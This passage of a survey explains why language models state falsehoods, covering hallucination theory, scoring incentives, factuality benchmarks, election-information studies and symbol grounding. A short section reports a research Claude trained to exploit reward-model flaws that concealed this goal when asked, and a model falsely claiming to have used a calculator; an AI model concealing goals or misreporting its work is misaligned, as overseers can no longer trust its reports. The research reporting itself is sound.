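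The design put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that it consistently answered correctly. However, truthfulness also fell with model size on the 380 unfiltered questions, and in a separate family of models not used for the filtering. Control questions suggest that the misconceptions themselves were the problem. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on such controls.

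By early 2022, further training had made InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic more truthful than the original GPT-3, and truthfulness rose with size again among the largest versions. Anthropic's model became less truthful with size if it didn't get the training that made it act on a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The best model at the time, which could search the web, still scored well below humans. The early finding therefore applies mainly to models that had only learned to predict text.

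### Why perfect data would still produce errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that imitation is not the only cause, because a base model would make false statements even if its training data contained none. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

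Their argument, which Nature published in revised form as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), starts from an easier task than writing. Suppose someone has to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting: accept a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above a fixed threshold, and reject it otherwise. If the model sorts badly, it must also write errors:

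$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible errors. The threshold for accepting a statement is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
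- $\delta$ concerns the accepted statements. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

A model can missort statements in two ways. If it accepts an error, it gives that error substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must go to other rejected statements, which are mostly errors if errors far outnumber valid statements.

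For example, 1,000 people might each have one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and a model might give all 365,000 statements the same probability. That probability is below the threshold, so the model rejects every statement and is wrong about the valid half of the test. $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is therefore 0.5, and $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the chance of guessing a birthday wrong.

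Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration, although it concerns the probabilities the model assigns to texts, not any confidence expressed in its output.

### Facts that appear only once

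Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no rules that a model can learn, so it can only know a person's birthday if it has seen it. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often a base model will have to guess. If the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then for a statement picked at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the data don't contain that person's birthday. A new question of the same kind therefore has about a 20% chance of asking for a birthday that the model has never seen.

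Let *s* be the share of training examples whose fact appears once, *N* the number of examples and *m* the number of wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In the example, *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 364. The two corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015, so at least 18% of the answers must be wrong if $\delta$ is zero. With only a million statements, this minimum drops to about 8%. The errors may be on other birthdays than those that appeared once, because the model may have memorised those. The number of birthdays that appeared once matters because it indicates how many never appeared at all.

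### What the theorem leaves open

The birthday result assumes that each answer is random, that it can be written in only one way, and that the questions resemble the training examples. Errors in the data or several ways to write an answer would probably lead models to make more false statements.

The theorem allows for a model that abstains, since "I don't know" counts as valid. Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because $\delta$ is large for a model that abstains much more often than abstentions appear in its training text. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to all others. It would make no errors but would predict text poorly.

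A more serious objection is that the result about rare facts explains too little. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) acknowledged that there is no statistical reason for models to make errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in training data, such as references to articles and books. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute miscounted letters to poor models. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

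The first inequality covers these cases because it applies to bad sorting from any cause, so it doesn't show which cause is responsible. The theory's most specific prediction is about one-off facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support it.

### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% likely to be right therefore scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses three points, the same guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better.

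If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns $p-(1-p)L$ points on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than $L/(1+L)$.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% | Average score of a guess at 80% | Worth guessing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
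| 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 21% correctly and 77% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16% correctly and 21% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore scores higher on plain accuracy, despite making more than three times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 22% to 20%.

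The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models can create the same incentive to guess if it rewards only correct answers, because "I don't know" then earns no more than a wrong guess.

The arithmetic shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much hallucination this causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data and methods to raise benchmark scores, but their paper includes no measurement of how strongly this affects the finished models. OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers don't base every decision on accuracy scores alone.

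### Telling the model how its answers will be marked

The proposed remedy is an open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a correct answer might earn one point, a wrong one lose three, and an abstention earn nothing. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Existing benchmarks could use the same questions with several different penalties.

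Kalai and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised every model's score. A developer judged by penalized scores would therefore have a reason to adopt it.

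Without the safeguard, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not follow the threshold rule at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold, so a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

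### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

Models often state things that are false for reasons other than missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), models read a description that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and had to pick the right person without searching the web. They also answered separate questions about the deciding facts for each scientist.

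Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, was wrong 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. For the other models and settings, that share was between 36% and 80%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the errors almost disappeared.

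Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training data override the deciding fact. In their illustration, a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, but a model still chooses Einstein over Fermi because it strongly associates Einstein with the theory. Fame alone did not explain the errors in their test, since models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that associations with a particular prize or institution matter more. They could not check how often these associations occurred in the training data, so this part of their explanation remains a hypothesis.

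These results limit what Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts can explain, but don't refute it. The questions always offered two names, so they provide little evidence about a model that invents a birthday when it could have abstained. Hu and colleagues exclude such inventions from their conclusions.

### Signals of knowing, and how they misfire

A model can abstain at the right times only if it has internal information about whether its answers are likely to be correct. Base models have some of this information. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but they became less reliable after reinforcement learning.

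Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, by default, push the model to reply that it can't answer. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that reply. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate these features enough, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

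The signal can be wrong because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This account is incomplete, however, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

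A signal of familiarity would help little with the scientists, because both may be familiar to a model. Hu and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B using its internal activity or how much its answers varied. They scored each detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where chance gives 50%. The detectors scored only 53% to 66%.

Moon had more success asking each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. A separate program converted the model's reply into a probability and applied the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this scored better than letting the models decide for themselves. But at 75%, a conversion fitted to one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than the models' own decisions. The models' replies contained useful information about their errors, but the conversion didn't transfer reliably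 to new questions.

### Error, ignorance and deliberate falsehood

A wrong answer alone doesn't show why the model gave it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such an answer isn't necessarily a random guess, and that an answer marked wrong may be valid if the answer key left it out. The birthday guesses suggest ignorance, but many of the errors about scientists do not.

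Showing that a falsehood is deliberate takes more evidence, because the model must have had the right answer available and have given the false one for a purpose. When instructed to be truthful, GPT-3 answered that the sweetener aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. When its prompt was full of examples in the style of a conspiracy theorist, it answered that aspartame causes cancer and diabetes. GPT-3 could produce the true answer but was continuing the role set by the prompt, so having the information is not enough to make a falsehood deliberate.

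Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely reported using a calculator to find a cosine, and it apparently had no correct value to hide. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, or giving an answer without caring whether it is true.

Anthropic's closest example of a model deliberately concealing something is a version of Claude that researchers trained to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, although features representing the flaws were active inside it. The experiment shows that a model can conceal something it represents internally, but not how often ordinary models do so, because researchers trained this one to have the goal.

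## How often are models wrong about facts, and how far do search and sources help?

A model's error rate depends on the questions, the tools and what counts as an error. On well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got about 1% of their claims wrong. On specialised questions that required citations, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60% of the time when it answered from memory and 30% of the time when it could search the web. In tests of everyday questions, such as how to vote, error rates mostly fall in between.

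### Answers from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures what a model can recall without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model can answer correctly, partly or wrongly, or decline to answer. If it gets *c* of *n* questions right and *w* wrong, its three scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{n-c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-w}{n}$$

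Unlike plain accuracy, the net score doesn't reward blind guessing.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got 12 questions in 100 wrong. It declined or only partly answered another nine. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The published scores are whole numbers, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

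The 57% rate covers only the questions that the model failed, and a model that knows a lot fails mostly on hard ones. Neither the 57% nor the 12% is an error rate for ordinary questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only about 4%, but its accuracy was clearly lower than Fable's. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so Argon's net score can't be higher than that. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Argon therefore got at most about 66% of the questions right. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, for example, it would get one or two wrong and decline or partly answer about 38.

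Fable would suit someone who can check each answer quickly, such as a programmer who runs a suggested command to see whether it works. That user would get 19 more correct answers per 100 questions than with Argon. Argon would suit someone who has to act on an answer without checking it, such as a traveller asking whether two medicines are safe together. On these figures, Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

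A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Asking a model about something invented also tests whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept a name only if an exact search of 3.4 billion documents found no match. They counted any response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

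The wording of the question made a large difference. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrongly accepted an invented term only 6% of the time when the question was whether it existed. When the question took the term's existence for granted, the model answered much more often:

| Question to Gemini 3.6 Flash | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6% | 9% |
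| What does it mean, or refer to? | 42% | 31% |
| When did it originate or happen? | 14% | 14% |
| Where? | 27% | 28% |

Gemma 3 12B, an older open-weight model, stated that the Delta Air train crash happened in North Tarrytown, New York.

The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase could still explain it sensibly. If a model did the same without indicating that its answer was a guess, Jung and Gonen's method would count the answer as a hallucination. Giving a date or place for something that doesn't exist is harder to excuse.

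The small open-weight models that made up the least also tended to decline more questions about common, real terms, so part of their good performance came from general caution.

### Checking the citations

Longer answers are harder to mark because they contain many claims, but citations give a judge something definite to check. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One is about how statisticians handle patients who leave a study before it ends. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

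A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then checks up to five claims from each answer:

1. It extracts the claim and the source that the model cited for it.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and reads full documents, including PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and separately whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

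Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for software packages and functions that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as a failure. To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other three fields, which still gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model.

The table shows the failure rates, in per cent, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

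| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming (whole answers) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped both models a great deal with research and medicine. It helped only Opus in law and only GPT-5.2 in programming. The rises for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming are small enough to be chance.

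A claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so the rates without search do not mean that most of what these models wrote was false. Without search, a model has to cite research papers from memory, which few people could do reliably, so the 60% is better evidence of how well models remember citations than of how well they remember facts.

Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Failure rates rose with each turn in the fields that required citations but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions there became narrower.

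### Real sources that don't say what the model claims

In one example from the study, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. This was wrong, because SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. The reference itself was correct, so a reader who only checked that the paper was real would have missed the error.

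This was by far the commonest kind of failure. On research questions, the two checks gave these failure rates:

| Model | Source wrong or non-existent | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models mostly found real sources, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model may recall a suitable title and guess at the contents, because titles appear all over the web while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Search does not always fix this, because it often finds a relevant paper but returns a link to a PDF that the model cannot open.

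Opus may have done better partly because it cited encyclopedias far more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open, and claims based on them are probably easier for both the model and the judge to check.

The judge makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. On whether the source was right, they agreed with each other on 93.5% of decisions, and the judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 97%. On whether the source supported the claim, those figures were 92.5% and 87.9%. An earlier judging method, which reads only the short extracts shown in search results, agreed with the students on 81.8% of decisions about support. A judge that differs from people on about one claim in eight can still detect a fall from 84% to 30%, but it can't reliably show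 which of two models is better if their scores are a few points apart. Nobody checked the judge against people in law or medicine.

### Tests with far fewer errors

Models score much better on other tests. LongFact's prompts require long answers on topics that the web covers well, and Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models have an error rate of around 1% on them even without searching. SimpleQA's questions each have one short, published answer, which makes them ideal for a search engine. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of them correctly, and about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little left to improve.

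Even a 1% error rate adds up over a long document, as it does over a long chain of reasoning. If errors are independent, a text with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. A developer can therefore describe the same writing as 99% accurate or as usually containing a mistake. Some tests use the stricter standard. In Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark of legal work, an otherwise perfect piece gets no credit if it contains one serious hallucination.

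Other tests supply a document and measure how faithful a model's output is to it. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has ranked models on this since 2023 by having them write summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how a separate model called HHEM checks each summary for statements the document doesn't support. Because such detectors have limits, Vectara's researchers developed FaithJudge, a model that judges faithfulness using examples of hallucinations labelled by people. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Vectara has also replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set, so a model's scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

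FACTS Grounding, a Google test, also supplies a document, but it asks for a useful response to a request. A model that copies two safe sentences from the document could do well on a summary test and fail here for not answering. A helpful model could do the reverse if it adds background that is true but missing from the document. The two tests can therefore rank models differently without either being wrong. Fan and colleagues object that all such tests partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the supplied text.

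*Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated Hacks/Hackers summary of Google's research, reports that the best models are wrong about a third of the time. The figure covers Google's wider FACTS leaderboard, which also tests recall and search, so it overstates how often models misreport a document they are given.

### Questions from voters

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of chatbots on questions that people really ask. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on the best known test, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. It covered seven products from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated.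 In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Error rates varied widely between models. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together made three-quarters of the clear errors. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used its API, through which software sends requests to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said its comparison of the API and the website had given similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI called the experiment unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT, but the company seems to have been referring to a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to suggest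 candidates.

Two other studies produced very different headlines. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research group that studies disinformation, found fault with 29% of answers to general questions in English. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed 90% of the time on questions about elections in a study by the company Forum AI. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted:

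| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD | Wrong | 6% |
| ISD | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| ISD | Wrong, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

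The first two studies found similar rates of wrong or outdated answers, 13.9% and 12%, which is the only measure they share. ISD found that another 16% of answers were accurate but left out something a voter would want to know, such as a deadline. Adding those would bring ISD's total to 45%. Forum AI's questions went beyond the practicalities of voting, and an answer about politics can go wrong in more ways than one about a polling day. The chatbots it tested were also months older, since its results came out in May.

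Leaving out information can do as much harm as getting it wrong. According to the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Voters who are given a wrong date can correct it if they also get a link to the official page.

### The same question every day

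Most of these studies examine a chatbot's answers over a short period. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked how accurate, consistent and up to date the answers were, how open they were about sources and uncertainty, and how fair they were on civic matters.

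Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But models repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Both errors matter to someone checking what benefits they can claim. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

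An earlier trial by Full Fact produced much worse examples because it started from false claims. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article debunking it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

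The 39 errors can't be turned into a rate, since Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were right and lists an error only once even if several models made it. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that the API differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and that giving a link to a social media post instead of the image itself affected the results. These are reasonable points about what a typical user sees, but a model still shouldn't confidently describe a picture it may not have been able to open.

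The user never disputes a correct answer in these tests, but models abandoned many correct answers when challenged this way in the climate study presented at COP31.

### What brings the rate down

Search helps most when a reliable page exists and the model can read it. In Full Fact's trial, reporters asked the models the same questions again after publishing their articles. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected themselves, and on other claims Grok and a Gemini model cited the new articles. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok dropped a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

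A fair test of chatbots as a place to look things up compares them with an ordinary search engine. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made this comparison in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), using false stories spread by foreign states. Chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results, although they too rejected the false story most of the time. So adding a language model to a search engine can help or hurt, depending on the product.

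Jung and Gonen noticed that search also helps with invented terms, because the model finds nothing and says so. They expect it to help less with rare but real subjects, where a search may return a few loosely related pages. Fan and colleagues found a similar difference without search. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains just enough about an obscure subject to encourage a guess.

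The effect of reasoning depends on the model and on where one starts. On HalluHard's legal questions, the results were:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Unsupported claims | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
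| Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

For GPT-5.2, switching reasoning on produced the large gain, and more effort after that made no consistent difference. For Opus, extra effort hardly changed the rate of unsupported claims but produced longer answers with more claims, so the number of unsupported claims among those the judge checked rose from about 547 to 651. Someone who has to verify every claim would have more work with the higher setting.

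Reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned, but it may help the model detect that the fact is missing. In the side experiment, GPT-5.2 declined more questions with reasoning than without, especially about obscure subjects. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, also made up meanings for invented terms less often at medium reasoning effort (41%) than at low effort (55%). These figures exclude the many attempts in which the model reached its token limit before answering.

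Abstention removes errors but also useful answers, and it works only if the model stops after declining. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to describe something invented. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and 11 of those contained a falsehood. Mistral 7B, for instance, replied that the Delta Air train crash was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in November 2017, which the researchers marked as another invention.

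## Can a model trained on text represent the world that the text describes?

Checking an answer against a source assumes that the words in the answer stand for things. Some early critics of language models doubted this, because a system trained only on text has never encountered anything the text describes. Experiments on small networks have since shown that learning to continue a sequence can produce an internal record of the situation the sequence describes, such as the position of the discs on a game board. Other networks made good predictions even though their internal record was incoherent. Whether any such record gives the words meaning depends partly on how one defines meaning.

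### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad challenged the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. People could interpret the output of such programs, just as they can read a book, but he asked how the symbols could mean anything to the program itself. He gave the example of someone who speaks no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more unknown signs, so the learner never connects any of them to a real thing, such as a horse or a tree.

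He proposed tying the basic words to the senses. A system would learn from examples to pick out horses and stripes, and attach a name to each. If someone then told it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it saw. Most words could therefore get their meaning from descriptions, as long as enough other words were connected directly to the world.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), turned the problem into an argument about language models:

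1. Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds, written marks or bytes.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. The training data of a language model contain only form.
4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover its relation to anything outside language.
5. A system trained only to predict text therefore can't learn meaning.

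Steps 1 and 2 are definitions, and step 3 was a fair description of the models of the time, so most of the dispute is about step 4. Bender and Koller support it with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" But it couldn't build the catapult, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

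The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus will eventually give itself away, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise endless replies. The second is that its messages mean nothing, even when they fool the islander. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, which counts against the first claim. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect, leaving only the claim about meaning.

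*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this criticism its best-known name, though much of the paper concerns other risks, such as the biases that models absorb from web text. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers find the result coherent because they are used to looking for a speaker's intention. It also states that generated text is not grounded in any model of the world, which researchers can investigate because it is a claim about what is inside the network.

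### Does a word need a thing to refer to?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. People understand "justice", which nobody can point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't exist. The meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or sell them as electronic tags, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to ideas such as payment, letters and delivery. Text reflects many of these relations because people with these ideas wrote it.

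The octopus then has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O. They also conclude that nobody can tell from a model's training data or design alone whether it has meanings. One has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

The theory works best for words like "and". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a sceptical paper, points out that such words don't refer to anything in the world, so the rules for using them in inferences could supply their whole meaning. For other words, relations may not be enough. In a mirror image of this world whose inhabitants also swapped the words "left" and "right", people would write exactly the same sentences as people here, so a network trained on those sentences couldn't tell which side "left"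 was on. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that a structural match between two things is easy to find and doesn't make one of them about the other.

Another reply is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered by using words as their community does. Most people who mention the Andromeda galaxy have never observed it, but they still refer to it because others have connected the name to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model trained on a community's writing may inherit reference similarly.

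Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea with two conditions from the philosophy of mind. The first, a causal condition, is that an internal state must carry information about a thing because that thing helped cause the state, as smoke carries information about fire. A language model's states can meet this condition indirectly, because the world affected the people who wrote the training text. The second, a historical condition, is that learning or evolution must have given the state a function that it can fail to perform, because a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

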